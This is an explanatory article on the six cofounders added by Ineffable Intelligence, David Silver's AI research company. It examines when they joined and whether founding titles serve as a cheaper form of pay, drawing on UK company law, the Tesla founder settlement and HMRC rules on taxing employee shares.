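# Ineffable Intelligence's six added cofounders and the use of titles to recruit AI researchers

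## What did Ineffable Intelligence announce, and what was the objection?

Ineffable Intelligence is an AI research company in London. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, launched it in early 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. On 7 September 2026, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune magazine's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that six more people had joined Silver as cofounders. A cofounder gets credit for starting a company, and custom and contract determine what else the title brings. The same day, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*, opened with the complaint that none of the six had founded the company. Its writer argued that the title is a form of pay that is cheaper than cash and helps recruit the next researcher.

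### Silver's company

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees when the laboratory started in 2010, and he became closely associated with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, usually in a game or a simulator, and gets a reward if the action helps it towards a goal. Over many rounds of trial and error, it learns which actions lead to rewards.

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, and in 2019 AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) broke the news of his departure in January. Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned to his job. He remains a professor at University College London.

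Silver thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are tied to what people already know because they learn mostly from text people have written. Ineffable plans to build a "superlearner", a system that would discover knowledge from its own experience, ranging from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, one of the venture capital firms that invested in Ineffable. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe the method as reinforcement learning with no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of human text.

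Kahn illustrates the reasoning with AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match. It looked like a plain mistake to the expert commentators but later proved to be a key to the win. People grading moves one by one might well have marked it down, and a program that learned from their grades would have stopped playing it. But Go has a clear winner, and the main technical doubt about the company is whether the method carries over to work where nobody can say exactly what winning means. The Next Web raised this doubt in the spring and again in September.

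Kahn counts Ineffable among the "neolabs", AI research companies started in the past few years and often led by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He also lists Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati helped to start after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Safe Superintelligence, whose founders include Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist.

### The money, and the words for it

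On 27 April 2026, Ineffable announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares to investors. It was the largest seed round in European history. Muvija M of Reuters reported that two American venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round and that Nvidia and Google took part. Google therefore owns part of a company that now employs four former members of its AI laboratory. On 16 June, Google Cloud (2026) and Ineffable announced that Google would also provide the new laboratory's computing infrastructure.

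The British state is also a shareholder. The British Business Bank, the government's development bank, invested $20 million. The government's Sovereign AI Fund invested a confidential amount, though the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* gives the fund's typical range as £1 million to £10 million.

The investors bought equity, which is part ownership of the company. Employees can also hold equity, either as shares or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price agreed in advance. The value of a stake depends on the company's valuation. The pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on a company just before new investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Press reports in February had put Ineffable at about $4 billion pre-money, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo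 creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. Adding the $1.1 billion investment gives $5.1 billion, which is the post-money figure the company's lawyers state in Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). If all $1.1 billion went into new shares, the investors in the round together hold 1.1/5.1 of the company, or about 22%.

The company issued new shares in the round, so everyone who already held shares now owns a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. For example, a hypothetical early holder with 10% would now have 10% × 4.0/5.1, or about 7.8%. Those shares would still be worth $400 million, which is 10% of $4 billion before the round and about 7.8% of $5.1 billion after it. Dilution at an agreed price therefore doesn't change the value of the holder's shares on the day, but it leaves the holder with a smaller share of whatever the company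 later becomes.

Startup equity usually vests, meaning that a person earns shares or options over time and keeps only part of the grant if they leave early. If a grant vests in four equal yearly portions, someone who quits after one year keeps a quarter of it. A headline figure for someone's equity is therefore what they will have if they stay until all of it vests.

In April, when investors agreed to the $5.1 billion, Ineffable had no product, no revenue and no public roadmap. The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) described it in the same terms in June, and it still had no product in September. Investors could assess Silver's record, the plausibility of his idea and the people he seemed likely to attract. Frank Chang, whose venture firm Flying Fish was the company's first backer, told the Seattle technology site GeekWire in April that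 Silver's pedigree would let him attract "the very best talent". For a company in this position, new recruits are almost the only progress outsiders can see.

### The six and their jobs

Kahn reported the following about where each person came from and what each now does. The job descriptions for Espeholt and Gorham come from their LinkedIn profiles.

| Name | Background | Job at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
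| Chris Apps | Google DeepMind, where he managed research programmes, including work on AlphaStar | Leads "mission acceleration" |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Google DeepMind, research on groups of AI agents; AlphaStar | Oversees the science team |
| Lasse Espeholt | Google DeepMind; helped to build Google's MetNet weather models | Compute, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Junhyuk Oh | Google DeepMind, reinforcement learning lead on AlphaStar | Runs reinforcement learning |
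| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that BioNTech bought in 2023 | Oversees research engineering |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish, a Seattle venture capital firm | Compute, fundraising and operations |

Oh is the clearest example of a scarce researcher. He was joint first author, and Silver a coauthor, of an October 2025 paper in *Nature* on getting a machine to discover a reinforcement learning rule. Such a rule determines how a program adjusts itself after each reward, and researchers normally write it by hand. According to The Next Web, the discovered rule, DiscoRL, beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari games. Kahn sees Oh's appointment as a sign that Ineffable intends to automate part of its own research.

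Czarnecki's best-known work also involved games. Besides AlphaStar, he worked on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where an agent has to cooperate with some players and compete with others. Descriptions of his last job conflict. In August, Fortune (2026) described him as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental, and The Next Web noticed the mismatch in September but could not resolve it. Either he moved twice within a year or one description was out of date.

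Two of the six are not researchers. Apps managed the large teams behind DeepMind's projects, and before that he worked on technology programmes at Barclays and Deloitte. Gorham came from venture capital. If Ineffable had used the cofounder title only to flatter scientists into joining, it would have had little reason to give it to a project manager and a venture capitalist. The two may still be very useful to the company. Its plan depends on huge simulations, so it has to buy computing power and raise the money for it, and Gorham is responsible for both.

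Her route into the company is also the best documented. GeekWire reported that she first wrote to Silver after he published "The Era of Experience", a paper arguing that knowledge drawn from human data was approaching a limit. She and Chang then discussed goals, strategy and recruiting with him over a long period. Flying Fish manages less than $250 million, but it wrote the company's first cheque about four months before the seed round. In that round, it made the largest investment in its ten-year history. Fortune and The Next Web date Gorham's approach to early 2024, which is hard to reconcile with GeekWire's order of events because Silver and Richard Sutton published the paper in 2025.

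### How the news came out

The six new cofounders updated their LinkedIn profiles to show their roles, and Fortune ran the story as an exclusive. Ineffable issued no press release about the cofounders. It confirmed the hires but declined to comment further. It also supplied a photograph of Silver with all six, which Fortune published with a caption that referred to "the seven Ineffable Intelligence cofounders".

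Kahn writes that the company confirmed "the hires". He quotes no statement in which Ineffable calls the six cofounders, and he himself calls them "new Ineffable hires" in one paragraph and cofounders in the next. The headline puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests that the magazine took it from somebody else, most likely from the profiles. The group photograph makes it unlikely that the company objects to the label. Still, the label was new in the company's public dealings. Its joint announcement with Google Cloud in June called Silver "CEO and Founder" and mentioned no other founder.

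Kahn found in Companies House, the UK company register, that a Canadian entrepreneur named George Rose set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025. A spokesperson did answer a question about this, saying that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get started and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder.

### The Next Web's argument

The objection starts from the claim that Ineffable gave the title "to six people who did not found it". The Next Web presents this as fact, and part of it is. The company was ten months old when the story appeared, and Rose, not any of the six, had registered it. But the article also says that all six "arrived this summer", while Kahn's report, which it draws on, said only that they had recently changed their profiles. GeekWire had already placed Gorham on the founding team, the people who join a company in its first months, in April. The claim also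 depends on what founding means. If a person can help found a company after somebody else has registered it, the registration date is weaker evidence than the article supposes.

The article then compares the six with Rose, who registered the company. His own LinkedIn profile and web page call him a "founding advisor", while the six, who came later, are cofounders. The comparison rests on reporting, except for the date of arrival. From it, the writer infers that the title at Ineffable no longer depends on who was there at the start and so must serve some other purpose.

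The article says that "the title works as compensation", that equity and status move researchers between laboratories, and that a founding credit costs less than cash. It cites no offer letter or recruiter as evidence, and neither it nor Fortune gives a figure for what any of the six earn or own. The implied reasoning is that a researcher would accept a smaller package from Ineffable than from a rival if it came with the title "cofounder". The difference is what the title is worth to the researcher, and the company saves that amount. The argument holds only if someone accepted less of something else in exchange for the title.

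The phrase "equity and status" also combines two things with very different costs. A bare title uses no cash or shares, but a title with a founder's stake uses shares even if it uses no cash, and at the April valuation each 1% of Ineffable is worth $51 million. The claim that the credit is cheap is therefore plausible for a bare title but doubtful for one with a large stake attached. It is unclear from the article which of these the six received.

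As background, it cites Zeki Data, a UK analysis firm, which tracked research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind made 49% of those hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. In mid-2023, about twelve people joined DeepMind in such roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Zeki used public information, so it missed some moves, and DeepMind still gains more researchers than it loses worldwide. These numbers make it plausible that a new company could draw people away, but they don't show motive, which is the subject of the argument about titles.

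The last claim, again an inference, is that the title "also recruits the next hire". This could be true in two ways. A researcher might see Oh and Czarnecki in the photograph and want to work with them, in which case their titles add little. Or a researcher might see that people who joined after the company's registration became cofounders, and hope for the same. The writer seems to mean the second, because the article closes by proposing to test whether the next few recruits of similar standing will think the title "worth having". The result would be hard to interpret. A seventh recruit might come for Silver, or for the computing power that Google is to supply, so further hires would be consistent with the argument but wouldn't confirm it.

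## Were the six there when the company was founded?

No published evidence places any of the six at Ineffable when George Rose registered the company in November 2025. By the end of April 2026, when the company was five months old, press reports had placed four of them there: Czarnecki, Espeholt, Gorham and Oh. Apps and Laterre have no public start date. UK company law has no category of cofounder, so it doesn't settle whether someone who joined within five months counts as one.

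### What the law records

Under the Companies Act 2006, one or more people form a company by signing a short document, the memorandum of association, and sending it to Companies House with an application and a fee, which was £50 online in late 2025. The people who sign are called subscribers. In a company with shares, each subscriber agrees to take at least one share, and the subscribers become the first members, or shareholders, when the company is registered. People who get shares later become members once the company enters their names in its register of members.

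The company also needs at least one director. Directors manage the company and owe it legal duties, and anyone who does a director's job counts as one, whatever their title. Most companies must also report their persons with significant control, meaning anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control.

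The register therefore shows who has been a director and who controlled the company at a given time, but it has no entry for founders or cofounders. The closest concept in English law is the promoter, a term from Victorian case law for someone who sets out to form a company for a particular project and takes the steps needed to get it going. Promoters owe duties of good faith to the company they are forming, so one who sells it a building, for example, has to disclose the profit. Judges use the category to decide who owes money to whom, and a lawyer or agent who only files the forms for a client usually isn't a promoter.

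Immigration law comes closer to the everyday meaning of "founder". The UK's Innovator Founder visa is for people who came up with the idea in a business plan or contributed significantly to it. But that test applies only to visa applicants, and no report connects any of the six with the visa.

Investors who buy into a British startup usually sign a shareholders' agreement, which often defines "Founders" as the people on an attached list and gives them particular obligations, such as vouching for the state of the company. The definition applies only within the agreement, so the people listed may not be the same people who call themselves cofounders in public. Ineffable has not published its agreement with its investors, so outsiders can't tell whether it lists one founder or seven.

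Ineffable therefore broke no company law by sharing the cofounder title, so The Next Web's complaint about people who "did not found" the company must be based on custom.

### What custom looks for

People who argue over founding credit usually appeal to some mixture of five facts about a person:

- They were present at the idea, meaning that they helped to decide what the company would do before there was a company to do it.
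- They joined before outside money, while only the founders and perhaps their friends had paid for anything.
- They bore the early risk, for instance by giving up a salary or spending savings on something that would probably fail.
- They hold a founder-sized stake, closer to the other founders' holdings than to an early employee's.
- They share control, through a seat on the board, a large block of votes or a real say in the big decisions.

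Hardly anyone insists on all five. Ronald Wayne drew up Apple's partnership agreement in April 1976, took a 10% share and pulled out less than two weeks later. Histories of Apple still generally count him as the third cofounder, with Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. He bore the risk only briefly and did not help build the business, but he was there at the start, which is also the plainest point in Rose's favor.

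A company can give a late recruit some of these things, such as shares or a board seat, at any time, but it can't change whether they were there when the idea came up or took the early risk. A recruit can therefore have everything a founder has except the history. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to call that recruit a founder, because one is thinking of the history and the other of the position.

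### How Tesla came to have five cofounders

The best-known dispute over who counts as a founder was settled by a contract. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated Tesla Motors in July 2003, and Ian Wright joined them within months. Elon Musk supplied most of the money in the first large funding round, in February 2004, and became chairman. The engineer J. B. Straubel joined that year. Eberhard lost the chief executive's job in 2007, and in May 2009 he sued Musk and Tesla in California for libel, slander and breach of contract. He also asked the court to declare him one of only two founders.

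A judge struck out that request in July. In September, six years after Tesla was incorporated, the two sides reached a settlement that let Eberhard, Musk, Straubel, Tarpenning and Wright all call themselves cofounders.

Musk and Straubel do poorly on some of the usual tests of who counts as a founder. Neither took part in the incorporation, Musk was the outside investor, and Straubel joined after Musk had invested. The argument for counting them is that both had wanted to build an electric car before they met Eberhard, and that Musk bore much of the financial risk and shared control from early 2004. Under the settlement, the parties had to stop fighting over the title, but they didn't have to establish which of these considerations was decisive.

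Tesla's case shows that people can agree on founding credit years later and include someone who joined well after the company was registered. Straubel joined roughly ten months after Tesla's incorporation. Ineffable was a little under ten months old when Fortune ran its story, so even a recruit who started that week would have joined no later in the company's life than Straubel did. The comparison is less favorable to Ineffable on funding, because Tesla had raised $7.5 million and had not yet built a car of its own when Straubel joined, while Ineffable had raised $1.1 billion.

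There is also no sign of a quarrel at Ineffable. Eberhard went to court to keep others from sharing his title, but Rose has made no public claim to be more than an adviser.

### November 2025 to September 2026

The exact registration date comes from CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a page that repackages Companies House data for sales teams. The dates for Rose and Silver come from Kahn's reports, and the approximate date of the first investment comes from GeekWire's report.

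| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Rose registers the company |
| About the end of December 2025 | Flying Fish writes the first cheque |
| 16 January 2026 | Silver becomes a director |
| 30 January 2026 | Kahn reports that the company is recruiting researchers and seeking investors |
| February 2026 | Rose ceases to be a person with significant control |
| 27 April 2026 | Ineffable announces the seed round |
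| 29 April 2026 | A blog reposts GeekWire's story, which has Gorham on the founding team |
| 16 June 2026 | Ineffable and Google Cloud announce their deal |
| July 2026 | Rose resigns as a director |
| 7 September 2026 | Fortune reports that the six are cofounders |

Silver was not a director of his own company for its first eight weeks. Kahn writes that he became one only after he had officially left DeepMind. The Next Web reported that he left in late 2025, while Kahn reported in January that DeepMind had told its staff of his departure that month. Both could be right, since Silver was on sabbatical and may have resigned before his employment ended. On 30 January his personal web page listed an Ineffable email address and still described him as leading DeepMind's reinforcement learning team.

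The first investment may have come before Silver became a director. GeekWire reported at the end of April that Flying Fish had written its cheque "just four months ago", which would be about the end of December, though the phrase could also mean mid-January. If four months is accurate, Flying Fish invested when Rose was the company's only director on paper, although the investors were plainly backing Silver.

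Nobody disputes that Silver founded Ineffable, so the register is a poor guide to who founded this company. The absence of the six from its first entries is therefore only weak evidence that they weren't founders. But showing that they were requires other evidence, and there is none for November 2025.

Lightspeed's portfolio page, *Ineffable Intelligence*, gives the founding year as 2025, while Sequoia's page gives 2026. The difference may be only clerical. But Silver became a director and raised nearly all the money in 2026, and dating the founding by those events makes it much easier to count people who had joined by April as founders.

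### "Arrived this summer"

The Next Web's statement about a summer arrival is probably wrong for four of the six.

Quartz (2026) covered the seed round on 27 April. A copy of the story on the news aggregator QOSHE, *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B seed round for London AI startup Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), names Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh as the rest of Ineffable's leadership team and credits Bloomberg. This second-hand account gives no job titles or start dates. A new company might also list team members who have signed contracts but still work elsewhere. Still, all three were publicly connected with Ineffable on the day it announced the funding, more than a month before summer.

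The evidence for Gorham is firmer. GeekWire's April story placed her on the founding team, based on her LinkedIn profile. The same sentence appears word for word in the version that a technology blog reposted on 29 April, Cook's *How a Seattle VC firm broke into the $1.1B seed round*, so GeekWire did not add it after April. GeekWire did revise another passage, adding that Chang declined to give the full size of his firm's investment.

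Gorham's work on the Google Cloud deal also points to an early start. Her LinkedIn profile credits her with helping to secure it, according to The Next Web. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported the deal on 16 June, as did The Next Web, so Gorham presumably did her part in the spring. Kahn and The Next Web's September article both wrongly date the announcement to July, which would be consistent with a summer arrival.

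None of this shows when Apps or Laterre joined. Neither man appears in the April stories from Quartz and GeekWire, and Kahn's September report gives no start date for anyone. They may well have arrived in the summer, or they may already have been at the company for months. Their absence from the April stories is weak evidence that they joined later, because a story about a funding round is much more likely to mention AlphaStar's reinforcement learning lead than a programme manager.

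The Next Web's writer may have seen a summer start date on one of the profiles, but the article doesn't mention one. It draws on GeekWire's April story for the account of how Gorham met Silver but leaves out that story's sentence about the founding team. The mistake may have come from Kahn's wording, since most readers would assume that people a company "has brought on" had just started.

### Czarnecki and Fundamental

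Czarnecki is the hardest of the six to place at the founding. He was also recently involved with Fundamental, which makes AI models for the tables of data that businesses keep. Daily Research News Online's *$255m Launch for Tabular Data Cruncher Fundamental* (2026) reports that Fundamental was founded in October 2024 and launched publicly on 5 February 2026. Headline, a venture capital firm that had invested in Fundamental, praised the founding team in a post about the launch and described Czarnecki as part of the technical core "from inception".

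He also co-wrote a white paper for the company, Garnelo and Czarnecki's *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*. It is undated, but it opens with the remark that more than six years have passed since Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton published the essay in March 2019, so Garnelo and Czarnecki finished the paper after March 2025.

Fundamental's backers were therefore still presenting Czarnecki as one of its strengths eleven weeks after Rose registered Ineffable. In late April, Bloomberg reported that he was part of Ineffable's leadership. But on 27 August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) still placed him at Fundamental.

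The simplest explanation is that Czarnecki moved between February and April 2026 and Nolan relied on an old description. When Kahn wrote in September, the six had only recently changed their LinkedIn profiles, so Czarnecki's could easily have still shown Fundamental in August. Nolan similarly lists Espeholt among the people who had left DeepMind but gives no new employer for him, four months after the Bloomberg report.

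But Czarnecki could also have agreed in the spring to join Silver and stayed at Fundamental until August. In that case, the April list was premature and The Next Web was right about him. Neither he nor either company has publicly explained the dates.

In November 2025 Czarnecki was, as far as anyone can tell, working on a different startup, and an investor had counted him in its founding team. On both versions, he has the weakest claim of the six to have been at Ineffable that month. There is no information about that month for the other five.

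### When Gorham first approached Silver

The reports also conflict about whether Gorham first approached Silver in early 2024 or after Silver published "The Era of Experience" in April 2025. Kahn cites GeekWire for the earlier date, but that date is not in GeekWire's current text or the April repost.

Cook's order of events, which puts the paper first, is probably more reliable, because Cook interviewed Chang, who had been part of the conversations with Silver. Gorham might still have met Silver earlier in another context. Cook and Kahn also differ on her rank at Flying Fish. Cook calls her a principal at the time of the first approach, usually the grade below partner in venture capital, and Kahn calls her a partner. A promotion in between would explain the difference.

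The conflict matters less than it seems, because on either date Gorham was talking to Silver before the company existed. Ineffable was registered seven months after April 2025 and nearly two years after early 2024. Their talks covered strategy and recruiting, topics cofounders would typically discuss.

Investors also talk about this sort of thing. Kahn describes Gorham's approach to Silver partly as groundwork, so that Flying Fish could invest early if he ever left DeepMind. Venture capitalists have many conversations like this and rarely become cofounders of the companies they back. Gorham did go to work at Ineffable, but her early contact with Silver was on Flying Fish's behalf.

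### Joining late or getting the title late

Someone can join a company in its first months and be named a cofounder much later. For at least some of the six, this fits the record better than joining in the summer.

Gorham's case is again the best evidence. In April her profile put her on the "founding team", in Cook's words, and by September she was a cofounder. She is the only one of the six whose description outsiders can compare at two dates, and it seems to have changed while she stayed at the same company. Silver was still the only founder in Ineffable's public dealings when it made a joint announcement with Google Cloud in June, seven weeks after Bloomberg's report on Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh. Lightspeed's page from about the same time lists him alone under leadership, as "Founder & CEO".

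This casts doubt on The Next Web's account of the dates but lends some support to its main argument. If most of the six had been at Ineffable since the spring, they were not the newcomers the article describes. But if "cofounder" recorded what they had done at the beginning, there was no obvious reason to wait until September to use it. The delay suggests that someone decided to grant the title between April and September.

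An obligation to a former employer would be one innocent reason for waiting. British employment contracts can contain long notice periods and non-compete terms, and a researcher still bound by either might not want to advertise that they had helped found a rival. Silver's own first weeks look a little like this, since he was still formally employed at DeepMind when a friend registered the company, and he joined its board after he left.

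No report mentions a notice period for any of the six, and the theory fits the known facts badly. Once Bloomberg had published the names of Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh, they had nothing left to hide from a former employer. Gorham's old firm owns part of Ineffable and had no evident reason to keep her move quiet. Notice periods would also have ended on different dates for different people, whereas all six profiles changed "recently", as Kahn puts it. If that means within a few weeks of each other, a single decision about the whole group more likely explains the changes. The company's photograph of all seven also suggests a group decision.

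A notice period could still explain when Apps and Laterre started work. Their start dates would settle this, but they are not public.

### The six, Rose and the customary tests

The table gives what the public record supports for each person.

| Person | Present at the idea | Joined before outside money | Bore early risk | Founder-sized stake | Shares control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | Possibly, through research with Silver | No evidence | Depends on start date | Not public | Senior job; not a director in June |
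| Espeholt | No evidence | No evidence | Depends on start date | Not public | Senior job; not a director in June |
| Czarnecki | No evidence | Probably not | Depends on start date | Not public | Senior job; not a director in June |
| Gorham | Partly, as an investor | No; she came from the first investor | Depends on start date | Not public | Senior job; not a director in June |
| Apps and Laterre | No evidence | No evidence | Depends on start date | Not public | Senior jobs; not directors in June |
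| Rose | Not public | Yes | Not public | Controlling interest until February | Director from November to July |

The idea behind Ineffable is largely Silver's, and he set it out in print with Sutton. If helping to think of the idea made someone a cofounder, Sutton would have a better claim than any of the six. Sutton has no known role at the company, and according to The Next Web he left another AI company, Keen, in July to start a reinforcement learning laboratory of his own.

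Of the six, Oh has the closest connection to the founding. His *Nature* paper with Silver came out a month before the company was registered. It ends with the suggestion that AI agents may soon discover the algorithms for advanced AI from their own experience, which is very close to Ineffable's plan. But they wrote it as DeepMind researchers, and working on the same science is different from planning a company together. Apps and Czarnecki worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which is an even more distant connection.

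Hardly anyone could have joined before the company took outside money, because it went less than six weeks without any if Flying Fish paid at the end of December. The test is easier to pass if "outside money" means the seed round, since Czarnecki, Espeholt, Gorham and Oh all had some connection with Ineffable by the time the round was announced or within two days afterwards. Many people would accept that reading for an AI laboratory, which can do very little until it can pay for computing power. But it is generous to Gorham, whose former firm was the first to invest.

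How much risk the six took depends on when they joined, and nobody has published those dates. Someone who resigned from a good job in December was relying on a company with one small investor. By February the press was reporting a valuation of about $4 billion, and anyone who joined after that could expect the company to be able to pay them for years. They could still lose time, and their shares could end up worth little. Their risk was closer to the one any employee of a well-funded startup takes than to what Eberhard and Tarpenning faced in 2003, with no investor for seven months.

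The register shows fairly clearly who controlled the company up to June. CorpSignals then listed two directors, one living in the UK and the other in Canada, whose appointment dates match Silver's and Rose's. None of the six was on the board. The site labelled the company "Solo founder", presumably because its software found only one controlling owner. The six may have a large say in practice, since between them they run the science, engineering, computing and fundraising, but that influence comes with their jobs and Silver could presumably take it away. The size of their stakes would be set out in share filings and contracts.

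Rose has a stronger claim to be a founder than any of the six on every measure that outsiders can check. He was there on the first day and before the first investment. He was apparently the only director for eight weeks, and was still one of only two directors when the company announced its $1.1 billion in funding. He also has experience starting technology companies. A press release, *ExperienceFlow.AI Appoints Dr. Geordie Rose, Founder of D-Wave Systems* (2025), credits him with founding D-Wave, which makes quantum computers, and the robotics companies Kindred and Sanctuary AI.

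He may have done less than his legal position suggests. A person who registers a company and takes its only share controls it, even if the share costs a penny and he means to hand it over in a few weeks. On 24 November, five days after he registered Ineffable, the press release announced that he had become a strategic adviser to a different AI company. That fits the account that he was doing a friend a favour at least as well as it fits a founder starting his next venture. It isn't strong evidence, since plenty of founders advise other companies.

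By the customary tests, Rose's help in getting the company running favours calling him a cofounder. Ineffable seems to give more weight to what came afterwards. Rose stepped back, while each of the six has a part of the company to run. If the title is for the people who will build Ineffable with Silver, it makes sense to give it to a head of research engineering who came late and not to the man who filed the papers. But a spokesperson's answer to Kahn about Rose also rested on whom Silver considers a cofounder. If Silver's opinion decides who gets the title, readers who see it on a profile can learn whom he values, but very little about when that person arrived.

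## Does the title bring a founder's share of the company?

Nobody has published how much of the company any of the six own, and even the size of Silver's stake is unknown. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reported that he will give away all the money he makes from his stake through Founders Pledge, a charity that collects such promises from entrepreneurs.

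The title itself carries no shares. A company grants equity by issuing shares or options under a separate contract, and it can give them to an employee with a modest title or withhold them from a cofounder. The cost of a given percentage to the person who gets it depends much more on the date than on the title, especially at Ineffable, whose valuation went from almost nothing to $4 billion in about five months.

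### The same stake before and after the round

Seed-round investors hold 21.6% of Ineffable, which leaves 78.4% for everyone else. Someone who owned 1% just before the round owns 0.784% after it, worth $40 million at the round's price. For comparison, the British Business Bank paid $20 million for about 0.39%.

A person who bought that 1% when the company was registered would have paid almost nothing. If a new company issues 10,000 shares at a penny each, 1% of it costs £1. But someone who joined the day after the round and wanted the same 0.784% would be asking for shares worth $40 million, which few researchers could afford. The company could give them the shares, but that would dilute the other shareholders, and the tax authority would treat the gift as pay.

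A share's value between those two dates is harder to determine. Flying Fish's first investment, around the end of December, set a price that neither side has published. Anyone who got shares after the press reported the $4 billion valuation in February would have struggled to argue that they were worth almost nothing. So the four who had some connection with Ineffable by the end of April may have arrived before the round but too late for cheap shares.

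An early promise of shares doesn't necessarily lower the tax either. If Silver had offered someone shares in December and the company had issued them in March, the tax would normally depend on their value in March.

### How HMRC taxes a late grant

In the UK, an employee who gets shares free or below market value generally owes income tax on the difference, according to *ERSM20500*, a page in the employee shares manual of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). In the page's invented example, Cheryl Hastings, a managing director, leaves for a rival company because it offers her 5,000 shares at their face value of 25p. On the day she starts, each share is worth £1.87. She pays £1,250 for shares worth £9,350, and HMRC taxes the £8,100 difference as earnings. She owes the tax even if she keeps the shares or the company forbids her to sell them for several years.

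With larger numbers, this could be a researcher leaving DeepMind for Ineffable. Calling that researcher a cofounder would not reduce the tax bill, because tax law has "no concept of 'founders' shares'", according to HMRC's *ERSM20240*. Before 2003, directors could easily claim that they had acquired their shares as founders and not because of their jobs, according to HMRC's *ERSM20210*. Parliament changed the law in 2003 to stop them.

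An original founder has the advantage of buying shares when the company owns almost nothing. A few pounds is usually full market value at that point, so the founder owes no income tax on getting the shares. If they later become valuable through normal commercial growth, HMRC doesn't treat that growth as pay.

HMRC's *SVM110050* uses two more invented companies to show how much outside investment can change the value of an employee's shares. At one startup, two founders have paid £1 a share and nobody else has invested, so HMRC accepts that £1 could be a reasonable value for an employee's shares too. At the other, an outside investor has paid £10 a share for a class with better rights. HMRC suggests taking at least 30% off that price, and possibly much more, to value the ordinary shares that employees get, which would make them worth £7 or less.

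The discount reflects what happens if the company does badly. Startup investors usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If Ineffable's investors have that right and somebody buys the company for $1 billion, the investors take all of it, and a cofounder with ordinary shares gets nothing, whatever their percentage.

The table compares two hypothetical people with the same holding after the round. It assumes the 30% discount and a recruit whose salary has already used up the lower tax bands, so the 45% top rate of income tax applies. In England, that rate applies to taxable income above about £125,000, according to the government's *Income Tax rates and allowances for current and previous tax years*.

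| | Bought 1% at incorporation | Got 0.784% free just after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Stake after the round | 0.784% | 0.784% |
| Value at the investors' price | $40 million | $40 million |
| Value as ordinary shares | $28 million | $28 million |
| Price paid | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Income tax on getting the shares | Little or none | $12.6 million |

The late recruit would owe $12.6 million in tax, in cash, on shares that they might be unable to sell for years. If they could readily turn the shares into cash, Ineffable would have to collect the tax through its payroll, under HMRC's *EIM11930*. Otherwise the recruit would normally pay it through a tax return.

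The true bill could be much smaller, because 30% is the low end of HMRC's suggested range. A 60% discount would make it $7.2 million. Rosalind Ltd, another of HMRC's invented companies, is more like Ineffable because it has no revenue, makes a loss and is funded by professional investors. HMRC gives no percentage for Rosalind and says only that the discount may be significant.

A title without shares, on the other hand, is tax-free. HMRC taxes benefits that are money or that the employee can turn into money, and nobody can sell the right to call themselves a cofounder. This slightly strengthens The Next Web's argument that the title is a cheap form of pay, as long as no large stake comes with it.

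### Ways to reduce or postpone the bill

The simplest solution is to grant options. A recruit normally owes no tax when the company grants them. When the recruit exercises them to buy shares, they owe income tax on the difference between what the shares are worth at that time and the price they pay. The recruit can usually wait until somebody buys the company, then exercise the options, sell the shares the same day, and pay the tax out of the proceeds.

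The disadvantage is that the growth is taxed as income. Suppose a recruit has an option to buy the shares in the table for $28 million, and the shares rise in value to $68 million. The tax on the $40 million gain would be $18 million at 45%. An early shareholder would normally pay capital gains tax on the same growth. The top rate of capital gains tax was 24% when the tax year began in April 2026, so the bill would be $9.6 million.

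The UK's Enterprise Management Incentives (EMI) scheme removes most of this difference. Employees normally pay no income tax when they use EMI options. Since 6 April 2026, according to HMRC's *ETASSUM50100*, most companies can grant these options if they have gross assets of no more than £120 million, fewer than 500 employees and no more than £6 million of unused EMI options. Ineffable raised roughly £800 million, so it is almost certainly too big. It could meet the asset limit only if investors had so far paid in a small part of the money, and any unpaid amount on shares already issued would still count towards the limit.

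The company may have qualified earlier. HMRC tests a company's assets on the day the company grants the option. Under HMRC's *ETASSUM52060*, money that investors have paid in advance for shares the company is about to issue doesn't count. Before 6 April the asset limit was £30 million, so a recruit who joined in the winter could have got EMI options if the company met the other conditions.

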